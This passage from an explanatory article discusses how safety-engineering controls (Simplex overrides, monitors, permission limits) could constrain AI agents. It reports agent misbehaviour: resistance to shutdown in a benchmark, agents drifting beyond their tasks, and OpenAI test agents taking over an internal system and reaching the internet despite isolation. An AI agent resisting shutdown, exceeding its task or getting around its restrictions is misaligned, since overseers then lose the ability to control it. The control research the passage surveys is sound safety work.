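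*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes an older design of this kind, the Simplex architecture. A capable but unproven controller does the normal work, and a simpler, verified one overrides it if an action would be unsafe. The override does not depend on why the first controller went wrong, so in principle it protects against an unintended aim as well as a bug. According to the paper, how to adapt such methods to language models is an open question. Part of the difficulty is that engineers can express an aircraft's safe speeds or a $500 spending limit as numbers, but can hardly do the same for a rule against misleading customers.

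Limits may also be enough to handle much of what goes wrong today. In a benchmark of realistic situations that Perez cites, resistance to shutdown was among the least common kinds of misaligned behaviour, at about 16%. Perez thinks agents usually fail by drifting beyond their task in small, reasonable-looking steps. In one study, a simple monitor caught about 95% of such violations, on average almost four steps in advance.

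*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons from disasters in aviation, nuclear power and other industries, objects to focusing on the model at all. It argues that harm arises from the way people, technology, organisations and incentives interact, so a more reliable or better aligned model is not enough to prevent it. The decision to leave the Lewis satellite unattended overnight fits that argument, as does OpenAI's decision to resume its test after agents had taken over an internal system.

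Limits on an AI agent have to withstand attempts to get around them, whatever the agent's aim. A line of cones at a mine won't stop a driver who is looking for a way through. OpenAI's test agents found a way onto the internet even though the company had tried to cut them off from it. Industrial safety engineers have some experience with deliberate attacks, though by people rather than AI agents. In 2017, investigators found malware that could reprogram the controllers responsible for safely shutting down a Saudi petrochemical plant. According to Perez, they discovered it only because it had shut the plant down by accident. An agent's permissions may need the kind of protection that engineers use against intruders, which goes well beyond what keeps a haul truck in its lane.

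An agent that stays within its permissions can still do damage. An agent allowed to move a database can also corrupt it, and if the company restricts its permissions enough to prevent that, the agent cannot do its job. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that its controls address agents that malfunction or that someone has compromised or misused. It does not cover an agent that works as engineered but pursues the wrong goal effectively. Barrett and colleagues also leave alignment out of their method.
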